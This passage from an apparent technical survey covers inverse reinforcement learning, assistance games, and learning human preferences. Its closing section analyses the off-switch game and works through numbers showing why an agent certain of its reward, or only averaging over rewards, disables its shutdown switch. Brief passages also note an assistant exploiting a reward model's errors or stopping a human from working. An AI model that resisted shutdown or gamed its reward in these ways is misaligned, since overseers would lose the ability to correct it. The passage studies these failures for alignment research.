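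Rawat and Rust also show that economists had reached nearly the same mathematics years earlier but explained the noise differently. In the economists' models, people choose optimally, and their choices look random only because the observer can't see everything they can. The two explanations fit the same data but suggest different kinds of help. For example, a good assistant would correct a driver's detour if it was a mistake, but not if the driver had a reason for it that the assistant couldn't see.

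### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even with perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour, and the right model of their noise, several rewards remain possible. Suppose a person stands in a hallway with two doors. The left door leads to a room with coffee and the right door to a room with tea, and after a drink they go home. Consider two rewards, with γ at 0.9:

- Reward A gives 1 for being in the coffee room.
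- Reward B gives 0.9 for going through the left door, and nothing for coffee.

Going left is worth 0.9 and going right 0 under both rewards, so the person behaves the same way whichever reward is the true one. If somebody then swaps the two rooms, an AI that fetches a drink according to reward A goes right and brings coffee, while one that follows reward B goes left and brings tea.

The general form of this ambiguity is called potential shaping:

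r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Φ can be any function of the state. It takes away at the next step whatever it added when the person entered a state, so every policy's return from a given start changes by the same amount. In the hallway, Φ is 1 in the coffee room and 0 elsewhere. The expectation over s′ uses the environment where the AI watched the person, so the cancellation can fail when the environment changes.

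Recent work has described this ambiguity more precisely but hasn't removed it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the theorem that, under the maximum-entropy model, behaviour in one environment determines the reward only up to such a Φ, however rich the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that behaviour doesn't determine the reward wherever the person has zero probability of going. Conversely, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (2025) explains that for any choice of state values, exactly one reward has those values and produces the observed behaviour.

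Researchers have to add an assumption to get a single answer. The 2025 paper selects rewards with a simple structure, such as those that are mostly zero. That wouldn't settle the hallway case, because A and B each contain a single non-zero reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a normalisation that picks one reward from each equivalent set. Economists often do this by fixing the reward of one action in each state, such as by setting the value of leaving a shop to zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the estimated reward can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly but mispredict what people would do in other situations.

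If the people being observed are responding to one another, their behaviour may reveal even less about their objectives. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that observing one fixed pair of policies in a game can leave the exact reward undetermined. It therefore aims to infer a reward under which one player's best responses to the other are approximately the same as under the true reward.

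Watching people in more than one environment is more informative. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that two sufficiently different environments, or the same environment with two discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant. In the hallway, seeing the person once after the swap would usually be enough. Restricting the form of the reward can also work. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which a simulated four-legged ant learned from demonstrations, and researchers then disabled two of its legs. A reward tied to the original body was useless, but a method designed to separate the reward from the body recovered one that let the ant learn to crawl.

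But a general-purpose AI will often have options that no person has ever had, and nobody can watch beforehand how people choose among those.

### Preference or mistake?

So far the AI has known how people turn their preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an AI that has to learn this too, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the link between reward and behaviour a planner, which includes all of a person's skill, biases and confusion. The AI sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the planner and the reward from it.

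Suppose a person always chooses coffee over tea. They might value coffee at 1 and tea at 0 and be a perfect maximiser, or value coffee at −1 and tea at 0 and be a perfect minimiser, who always does what is worst for them. Both explanations predict the same choice, but an AI that believed the second would take the coffee away. Swapping the rooms wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, because the maximiser and the minimiser would both follow the coffee. Unlike the ambiguity about doors, this one would therefore remain even if the AI observed the person in every possible environment.

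The first theorem is more general and almost trivial to prove. Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because for every behaviour there is a planner that produces it regardless of the reward. An AI that knows nothing about the planner can't rule out rewards under which its own policy does at least half as badly as the worst case.

Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward, and argue that this doesn't help:

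- The minimiser with the negated reward is about as simple as the maximiser with the original one, since a program can turn one into the other by adding two minus signs.
- Some absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible. For instance, the person might get a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do, and never make a mistake.
- A sensible explanation has to include a great deal of detail about human bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

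The last of these points is a conjecture, and the whole argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language. The pair of minus signs is enough to show that the AI needs some assumption about people, whether or not the conjecture is true and whichever language is chosen. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and think people must share many of them, since people often agree about who is being irrational.

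The theorem shows that designers have to add an assumption, but it does not show that a suitable one is hard to find. Even the very weak assumption that people are better than chance at getting what they want is enough to exclude the perfect minimiser.

Even ordinary behaviour can be hard to interpret. Suppose someone says they want to stop smoking and then buys cigarettes. They may want to smoke and say otherwise to please their family, or they may want to stop and find it hard. An assistant should probably add cigarettes to the shopping list in the first case and leave them off in the second. Asking the person is sensible, but their answer is also behaviour, and to interpret it the AI needs a view about when people mean what they say. Economists who study tennis have met the same problem when inferring beliefs rather than objectives. Rawat and Rust report that they could infer what professional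 players believe about their serves only because they could assume that the players want to win.

### Errors in the assumed human

Every model of people is somewhat wrong, so it matters which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify the harmless errors for the three standard models, assuming unlimited data. They use two standards of success. The weaker standard requires the learned reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward. The stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, which matters if training produces a mediocre policy.

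| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal | None | None (the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right) |
| Noisily rational | Any, if the person still takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

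The noisily rational model is much more robust than the assumption of optimality, which is a good argument for using it. If someone goes left 60% of the time when the formula predicts 88%, the AI can still identify the best action. But the person who turns left from habit while wanting tea violates the condition in the table, because their most frequent action isn't their best one.

If the learned reward must be exactly equivalent to the true one, none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong description of how the world works. Suppose a person with a γ of 0.5 faces the earlier choice between a job worth 1 at every step and a payment of 5, and takes the payment. An AI that assumes a γ of 0.9 will infer that the job is worth at most 0.5 a step, because it mistakes the person's impatience for dislike of the job. Skalse and Abate expect small errors in γ to do only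 small harm, but they leave that case for later work. They also find that none of the standard models can guarantee that the learned reward has the right optimal policies if the environment changes, even when the model contains no errors.

### Corrections and comparisons

People also reveal what they want in ways other than doing the task themselves, and the same formula can cover many of these. Suppose a robot is carrying a mug of coffee over a laptop, and a person can push its arm aside. The effort of pushing lowers the person's reward by 1. If they care about the laptop, the new path is worth 3 more to them, for a net gain of 2. If they don't, pushing is a net loss of 1. If the AI starts at even odds that they care and β is 1, a push raises that probability to 0.77.

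If the person doesn't push, the belief falls to 0.14. That inference is reasonable if they were watching, but if they were on the phone, the lack of a push isn't evidence of anything. An AI that ignores this difference will wrongly conclude that people approve of whatever they don't notice.

Amin, Jiang and Singh study repeated inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI acts for a person in one task after another. Whenever the AI's behaviour surprises them, the person corrects it by demonstrating what they would have done. The aim is to keep the number of surprises low. This is a natural way to use a person's attention, provided that no single surprise is a disaster.

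A comparison is a choice between two outcomes, A and B, and the usual model is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

People can judge which of two dives is better even if they can't dive themselves, so comparisons can teach an AI things that nobody could demonstrate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is used to train many language models, relies on such comparisons.

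### The written reward as evidence

A reward function, even a faulty one, also gives evidence of what its designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an AI should treat the written reward as an observation about the designer's goal, not as the definition of it. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, so her reward leaves it out, and the robot later encounters some.

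The inference has four steps.

1. Alice has a true reward with weights w* on the features of a route. She imagines a training environment and picks a written reward w̃ that she expects to work well there.
2. The AI assumes that she chooses well but imperfectly. The probability of w̃ is proportional to exp(β w*·φ̃), where φ̃ is the expected feature totals of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment.
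3. Bayes' rule reverses this to give a probability for each possible true reward: P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*). Z adds up the same exponential over all the rewards Alice could have written. Computing it exactly would mean solving a planning problem for each of them, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it.
4. The AI plans cautiously with the resulting distribution.

In a simple interpretation of one of the approximations, the AI works out how it would behave in the training environment under the written reward, then runs ordinary IRL as if Alice had given β demonstrations of that behaviour.

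The training environment has no lava, so the lava total in φ̃ is zero, and Alice's choice gives no information about the weight on lava. Suppose the AI assigns equal probability to weights of −10, 0 and +10. Reaching the target adds 20 to the reward, and each step subtracts 1. The short route takes 4 steps and crosses one square of lava, and the route around the lava takes 8 steps.

| Route | Lava at −10 | Lava at 0 | Lava at +10 | Average | Worst case |
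|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the lava | 6 | 16 | 26 | 16 | 6 |
| Around it | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

An AI that maximises the average reward across the objectives it considers possible drives over the lava, just like one that takes the written reward literally, so its uncertainty doesn't change what it does. A cautious AI compares the worst cases and goes round the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 5% lava, and they measured how often the robot drove into it. In the easier versions, the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain, and the cautious robot reliably avoided lava. It also avoided lava that registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The two sensors had always agreed in training, so the robot couldn't tell which one Alice's reward depended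 on, and it went to a target that registered on both.

In the harder versions, the robot saw only 50 raw measurements of each square and had no indicator for lava, but it still did better than a robot that followed the written reward. Every method did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because there was a good chance the classifier would label some of the lava as target.

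These are small environments with linear rewards and simulated designers, so they demonstrate the idea more than its usefulness. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows nonlinear true rewards, as long as Bayesian inference over them is feasible. Caution can also make the robot avoid something good. If the unfamiliar square held a pot of gold, the table would be the same and the robot would still avoid the square. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the AI should ask the designer in such cases.

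The method also protects only against situations the designer didn't consider. If the vacuum robot could already dump its dirt in the training environment, the written reward would have led it to do so there, and that behaviour would count as evidence of what the designer wanted.

### From inferring a reward to acting on it

Even if an AI correctly learns that a person wants coffee, it should not adopt that reward as its own. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Dylan Hadfield-Menell describes a robot that watches someone wash their face and get a coffee in the morning. If the robot naively optimises the reward it infers, it washes its own face and then tries to drink coffee.

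IRL describes the task from the person's position, so a robot that adopted the reward for "get coffee" would get coffee for itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead gives the robot a fixed objective, to maximise the person's reward, and the robot learns what that reward is. It can then make the coffee while the person is washing their face, which is more helpful than copying anything it saw the person do.

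The AI should act on its current belief while remaining uncertain. At 0.77 for coffee, bringing coffee has an expected value of 0.77 × 2 ≈ 1.53, and bringing tea 0.23 × 1 ≈ 0.23, so it should bring coffee but keep the 0.23 probability for tea. If it treats coffee as certain and maximises accordingly, it has a fixed reward again, this time one that nobody wrote or checked. It would then have the same reasons to protect that reward from correction as an agent whose designers had written its reward by hand.

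Standard IRL also assumes that people behave as they would if no robot were there. But someone who wanted a robot to make their coffee would show it where they keep the spare beans, rather than silently make a cup as efficiently as possible.

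## What changes when the human takes part in the problem?

Showing a robot how to help takes time now but saves work later. An assistance game models this kind of situation. A human and a robot act in the same world and share one reward, but only the human knows what it is.

### The elements of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the model as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). They write it as a tuple:

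(S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ)

Most of its elements have a counterpart in the MDP.

| Element | In an MDP | In an assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| States | S | S, which both players see |
| Actions | A, for the agent | A_H for the human and A_R for the robot |
| Transitions T | Depend on the agent's action | Depend on both players' actions |
| Reward | One function R | A function R for each θ in Θ |
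| Start | A state s₀ | A distribution P₀ over states and θ |
| Discount factor | γ | γ |

Here θ stands for what the human wants, such as a recipe or a balance between speed and safety, and Θ is the set of possibilities. The game begins by drawing a state and a θ at random from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players act and then see each other's actions. The robot's policy can depend on the states and actions it has seen but not on the rewards, so it learns about θ only from what the human does.

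A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together give the highest expected return. The reward needs no separate term for teaching, learning or asking questions. The human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, because a robot that knows θ will get a higher return for both of them.

Economists study a similar relationship between employers and employees. In their models, employees have their own goals, so the employer has to design incentives. In an assistance game, the robot's only objective is to maximize the human's reward, so it works against the human only because it doesn't know θ. This relies on the large assumption that engineers can build a robot with that objective.

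### One planner for two players

Games in which the players have different information are usually much harder to solve than MDPs. The human's best action depends on what the robot will infer from it, which depends on how the robot expects the human to act, and so on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this regress by imagining a coordinator that sees only what both players see. The coordinator doesn't know θ, so it gives the human a rule that assigns an action to each possible θ, and it gives the robot an action.

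*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. The coordinator might tell the human to prepare bread if they want a sandwich and tomatoes if they want soup, and tell the robot to prepare bread in either case. If the human then prepares tomatoes, the coordinator learns that they want soup. The two-player game has become a POMDP with a single decision-maker, the coordinator, who can't see θ. Its hidden state is the pair (s, θ).

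The coordinator and the robot have seen the same things, so they hold the same belief b about θ. After each human action a_H, Bayes' rule updates it:

new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(a_H | s, b, θ)

If two histories lead to the same state and the same belief, the coordinator faces the same prospects after both and can give the same instructions. The belief is therefore a sufficient statistic, so the robot can discard everything else about the past without losing expected reward.

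The coordinator still has many rules to choose from, and the number grows exponentially with the number of recipes. If the human can prepare bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing, there are 4² = 16 rules for two recipes and 4¹⁰, about a million, for ten. Malik and colleagues remove this growth by using the fact that the human knows θ. Once the robot's plan specifies a response to each human action, the planner can calculate the human's best action for each θ, so it has to search only over the robot's actions. The same calculation works for a noisily rational human. This method made finding exact solutions several orders of magnitude faster, but the problem remains a POMDP, and no known algorithm solves POMDPs efficiently in general.

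The reduction also assumes that the players can agree on their rules before the human sees θ. If signaling doesn't reduce the reward, the best agreement may be a code. With 1,024 possible rewards and four actions, the human could spell out θ in five moves, since 4⁵ = 1,024. The robot would then face a known reward. But a person who could do that could have written the reward down instead. People often don't know their own preferences well enough to report them, and nobody can program them to follow a coordinator's rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that perfect coordination is infeasible, and treat the optimal pair of policies as the best the two players could achieve.

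### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small game to show that acting normally can be a poor way to teach. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

First suppose the human acts like an expert who ignores the robot. Two paperclips are worth 2θ, two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), and one of each is always worth 1. The expert therefore makes two paperclips whenever θ is above 0.5, and one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that sees two paperclips concludes that θ is between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. It won't learn anything more, so it should act on the average. At θ = 0.75, 90 paperclips are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50,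 so it makes 90 paperclips.

If θ is actually 0.52, the totals are:

two paperclips, then 90 paperclips: 1.04 + 46.8 = 47.84

one of each, then 50 of each: 1 + 50 = 51

By making one of each, the human gives up 0.04 on their own turn and gains 3.2 on the robot's turn.

The same comparison gives every θ for which this is worthwhile. Two paperclips lead to a total of 92θ, two staples to 92(1 − θ), and one of each to 51. One of each is best when

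92θ ≤ 51 and 92(1 − θ) ≤ 51

which means that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554.

A robot that expects the human to teach this way responds just as before. If the human makes two paperclips, the robot now infers an average θ of about 0.78 and still makes 90 paperclips. If the human makes one of each, the robot infers an average of 0.5 and makes 50 of each. Neither player can then do better by changing only its own policy.

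The benefit is small in this game. The interval covers about 11% of the possible values of θ, and teaching raises the average total only from 69 to about 69.3. The example proves that expert demonstrations can be suboptimal, but not that they are usually much worse.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a clearer benefit in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards, where robots did significantly better when they learned from routes chosen to be informative than from an expert's routes. In one case, the expert went straight to the most valuable area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A demonstrator who chose an informative route also visited the other valuable area.

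### Pedagogic humans and pragmatic robots

A pedagogic human chooses actions partly for what the robot will learn from them. A pragmatic robot assumes the human is doing this and interprets their actions accordingly. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) took these ideas from research on how people teach each other. In its model, the human is noisily rational, but the value of each action includes its effect on the robot's belief.

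In one example, the human wants soup but the robot believes they want salad. Only the salad contains spinach, and the human waits instead of adding it. A literal robot assumes that the human acts as if the robot already knew the recipe, so it fails to work out that they want soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and switches to soup.

Fisac and colleagues also solved a version with four recipes. When the human was fairly rational (β = 5), the pedagogic human and pragmatic robot made the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% under standard IRL. When the human often acted at random (β = 1), subtle signals were of little use, and the figures were 29% and 24%.

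The players also need to share a convention. Suppose the human presses a blue or red button to request a blue or red object. Matching the colours is a solution, and so is swapping them if both players expect the swap. If the players follow different conventions, the robot brings the wrong object every time. People tend to settle on the obvious convention, but that choice does not follow from the mathematics of the game.

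### A human who cannot redirect the robot

Lazarski and Fisac (2026) show in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that literal interpretation can leave a person with no influence over the result. In their example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes. They have already stacked one block on another, and each has one block left to place. The human goes first. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block scores 1 and each incorrect block scores −1.

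Suppose the human wants A, and the robot starts with a probability b that they do. A person working alone towards A would always add a side block next. A person working alone towards B could add either block first, so they would start with the side half the time. If the human adds a side block, ordinary IRL therefore gives:

P(A | side) = b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

The robot adds another side block only if this probability is above ½, which requires b > 1/3. If b is 0.2, the probability rises only to 1/3, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If the human puts their block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that they want B and completes B with a side block. So the human gets B whatever they do. The formula already assumes a perfectly rational human, so assuming a more rational one wouldn't help.

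Lazarski and Fisac's method adds two steps of reasoning. The robot imagines a literal robot that responds as above but sometimes makes mistakes. It then works out what a human would do if they were working with that literal robot. With b at 0.2 and a β of 1 for the imagined robot's choices, it adds a side block 34% of the time after a side block, and a top block 12% of the time after a top block. The human's expected scores are then:

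| Human's block | If they want A | If they want B |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A human who thinks ahead adds a side block if they want A and a top block if they want B, so the pragmatic robot can treat a side block as proof that they want A, however unlikely A seemed at first. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this reasoning solves the whole game whenever it gives each goal its own identifying actions and those actions leave the human no worse off. Computing the solution is then about as fast as solving the problem with a known goal.

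The proof assumes an almost perfectly rational human who reasons about the robot in this way. In the example, if the human's own β is 5, a side block raises the pragmatic robot's probability for A to only 71%. If β is 1, the probability is 31%, and the robot still builds B.

The signal also depends entirely on the imagined robot's mistakes. If that robot made none, a human who wanted A would score 0 with either block, and one who wanted B would score 2 with either, so neither would have a reason to choose the informative block. Lazarski and Fisac tested the method only on calculated examples, in which the human can't remove a block or say "no".

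### When the model of the human is wrong

Real people may not teach in the way a pragmatic robot expects. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse, interpreting a teacher literally or interpreting a literal person as a teacher. The block game illustrates their answer. With b at 0.2 and perfectly rational players, the average scores are:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
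|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pedagogic human | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The literal robot always builds B, which is right 80% of the time. The pragmatic robot does best with a pedagogic human. But a literal human who wants B adds a side block half the time, and the pragmatic robot then wrongly concludes that they want A.

Milli and Dragan prove that the second mistake is never the better one in any game where the players share a payoff:

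pedagogic human, pragmatic robot ≥ pedagogic human, literal robot ≥ literal human, literal robot ≥ literal human, pragmatic robot

The first and last steps hold because each robot is the best response to the human it expects. The middle step holds because a pedagogic human, by definition, does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal human does.

They then used data from 60 people who moved through a grid with three colours of tile, each of which could be safe or dangerous. Some participants were told only to score points, and others knew that a learner would see their route. The literal robot inferred the reward at least as accurately as the pragmatic robot in both groups, including the one that was trying to teach. This seems to be partly because people vary. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the teaching group. In simulations, this variation lowered the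 pragmatic robot's accuracy by about ten percentage points, which was not enough to explain the whole result.

Milli and Dragan show that a model that predicts people's actions better than another can be worse at identifying the objective behind those actions. They warn against replacing the problem of specifying an objective with the equally hard or harder problem of specifying a human.

Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more strongly to what people do, even if its model of them is wrong, and so gives them more control. That is true for someone who wants A in the block game, but it also means that some people who want B get A. Which robot is better depends on whether wrong initial beliefs are a bigger problem than people who don't teach.

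### A game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Most early experiments with assistance games had only a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The game is a simplified version of Minecraft in which a human builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. Both can move around and place or break blocks. Each correct change earns a reward of 1, and each incorrect change earns −1.

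Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a model of the human, which turned the game into a POMDP for the assistant. They then trained assistants with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but these assistants built little or nothing. Most blocks that an untrained assistant places are wrong, so early training mainly taught it not to place any. The shared reward also depended on what the human did, which made it harder to tell whether the assistant had helped.

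AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on it. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero's search needs to know what state and reward will follow each move. In an assistance game, the next state depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on the hidden goal. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a neural network with four outputs:

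- which actions look promising for the assistant;
- how much future reward to expect;
- how likely each type of block is at each location in the finished house;
- what the human will do next.

The search uses the last two outputs to fill in what the assistant can't see.

They tested the assistants with a simulated human on houses that had not appeared in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
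|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when it acted from its trained network without searching, so its advantage didn't come from extra computation during the test. The best version of PPO also had an easier training signal, because it received reward only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward setup is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might stop the human from working so that it can do the work itself.

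To model the human, the researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight models. Models trained only to maximise reward built much faster than the people did and predicted the people's actions poorly. The researchers chose a model that combined planning with imitation of the people they had recorded.

In a later test with real people, each participant did a practice round and then built the same house four times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human assistant, and with a model fine-tuned to imitate a human assistant. Participants rated helpfulness out of 5, giving AssistanceZero an average of 3.1, the imitation model 1.7, and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the other misplaced blocks too, so it was using the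 correction as evidence about the whole plan.

This is good evidence that a large assistance game can be solved well enough to help people. But Laidlaw and colleagues had a dataset of finished houses, so they knew each goal exactly during training and could calculate the true reward. No comparable dataset exists for most of what people want from a general-purpose AI.

### Asking before acting

An assistant that can talk can ask the human questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats messages as actions in an assistance game and penalizes them, since people have to read questions and write answers. The assistant asks only if it expects the answer to improve its later actions by more than the penalty.

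In the previous section's example, the AI gave coffee a probability of 0.77, and bringing it immediately was worth about 1.53. If the AI asks first, it will bring the right drink, either coffee (worth 2) or tea (worth 1), for an expected value of about 1.77. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the question itself reduces that value by less than about 0.23.

If the person can send back a wrong drink, acting first may be better than asking. Suppose each question or correction lowers the reward by 0.1. An assistant that asks first loses 0.1 every time, while one that brings coffee first loses it only the 23% of the time that it needs a correction. Acting first is then worth about 1.74, compared with about 1.67 for asking first.

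REVOIR, a system by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, uses a language model to suggest what the user might mean, judge how well each suggestion fits the conversation, and simulate the user's answers. In a simulated kitchen, it satisfied 56–59% of users' hidden preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, REVOIR relied more on corrections when they were available. However, it looks only one question ahead, and language models played the users in both tests.

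### How well can the players learn to cooperate?

The human and the assistant may have to work out a convention through repeated interaction. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. In each round, the human sees what they want and acts, the assistant responds, and both receive the same reward. The paper gives efficient algorithms that, over many rounds, earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned.

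Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

The proof uses games in which the human's actions are only signals. Suppose the human has k buttons and the assistant responds to each by bringing a particular tray. Each tray holds several dishes, and the human is satisfied if the tray includes the dish they want. If they are equally likely to want any dish, the best policy assigns the buttons to the k trays that together hold the largest number of distinct dishes. Choosing those trays is the maximum coverage problem, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than a 1 − 1/e fraction of the best possible coverage is computationally hard.

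The number comes from a simple greedy method. Suppose there are two buttons and eight dishes. Tray X holds dishes 1 to 4, tray Y holds 5 to 8, and tray Z holds 2 to 6. A greedy planner first picks Z, which has the most dishes, and then Y, which adds two more. It covers seven dishes, although X and Y would have covered all eight. In general, each greedy choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible coverage. After k choices, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best possible coverage, which is always below 1/e.

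This limit applies to the worst case, and the proof depends on the human having fewer signals than possible wishes. If there were a button for every dish, the tray problem would be easy. The result therefore seems more relevant to a robot that has to interpret a few physical gestures than to an assistant that understands speech. The positive result is restricted to an assistant that sees the reward after every round, whereas the assistant in the original game has to learn from the human's actions alone.

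### What designers still have to specify

Critics object that an assistance game merely replaces specifying a reward with specifying a prior over rewards. The prior does matter. In the block game, changing b from 0.4 to 0.2 makes a literal robot build the wrong shape for someone who wants A. In the earlier lava example, the robot's beliefs about lava came entirely from the prior.

However, evidence can correct many errors in a prior. Each time a person chose coffee in the earlier example, the odds in favour of coffee rose by a factor of about 3.3. Even if the AI had started with odds of one in a million, 12 such choices would have made coffee the more likely explanation. A written reward that gives coffee no value stays wrong however often the person chooses it. So if evidence is plentiful and the model of the human is good, the prior doesn't need to be accurate, but it must give the truth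 some probability, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. That is difficult when nobody can list everything a person might care about. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that trustworthy priors may not be available for intentions expressed in language.

One response is to help people without inferring their goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) proposes training assistants to bring people quickly to situations where they have many choices. A coding assistant trained this way writes the predictable parts of a program and leaves the important design decisions to the programmer. This method needs no prior over rewards, but without information about a person's goals, the assistant can't tell which options matter to them.

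Another objection, which is correct, is that solving an assistance game is still reward maximisation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe value alignment as a "cooperative and interactive reward maximization process". If the human's policy is fixed, the game is a POMDP, and AssistanceZero solves it by reinforcement learning. The objective is still a sum of scalar rewards. Because θ stays the same throughout, the game doesn't cover people who change their minds.

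The robot is no longer given the objective, and the human's actions become evidence about it. In the original game, the robot can't gain by changing a reward signal, because it doesn't receive one. It can't gain by flattering or misleading the human either, unless that improves the outcome according to θ.

These advantages are weaker once designers have to train a real system. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in an assistance game, where a second model is given the user's task and scores whether the assistant completed it. They argue that fooling the user would still get the assistant a low reward. But the second model's score is again a reward signal, and the assistant could learn to exploit its errors.

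Even a robot that solves the game perfectly treats an instruction or correction like any other human action, not as a command. The robot gives it only as much weight as its prior and its model of the human imply.

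## Does uncertainty about the reward make an AI accept correction?

An AI that is certain of its reward has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley argue that an AI that is uncertain about what people want has a reason to let them, because people tend to switch it off when it is wrong. The argument is correct under certain conditions, but uncertainty alone isn't enough to make an AI accept correction.

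### Uncertainty that nothing can reduce

Consider again the agent whose task is worth 10, with a 30% chance that people shut it down first and a cost of 1 for disabling the switch. Suppose it no longer knows what the task is worth, and gives equal probability to 20 and 0. Its expected returns are:

leave the switch: 0.7 × (½ × 20 + ½ × 0) = 7

disable the switch: (½ × 20 + ½ × 0) − 1 = 9

These are the same numbers as before, so the agent still disables the switch. This happens in any MDP where the agent can't learn more about its reward. A return is a sum, so averaging over the possible reward functions gives the same result before or after adding up the steps:

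Σ P(θ) E[R_θ,₁ + γR_θ,₂ + …] = E[R̄₁ + γR̄₂ + …], where R̄ = Σ P(θ)R_θ

The agent behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average reward R̄. The robot that drove over lava because its average weight on lava was zero is an example.

Uncertainty starts to matter when the agent can learn before it acts, because it can then choose a different action for each θ. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, studies a game in which a person reveals the objective only after a delay. The AI's best strategy is to maximise its expected performance over the plausible objectives, which gives it a reason to avoid actions that would leave it unable to achieve a likely objective before it learns which one is correct.

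### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, treat the press of a switch as something an AI can learn from. The AI has thought of an action that is worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the AI has only a probability distribution over it. The AI moves first and has three options. It can act at once, which includes disabling the switch, or propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either switches it off or lets it go ahead. Both players receive the same payoff:

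| AI's choice | Human would switch it off | Human would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

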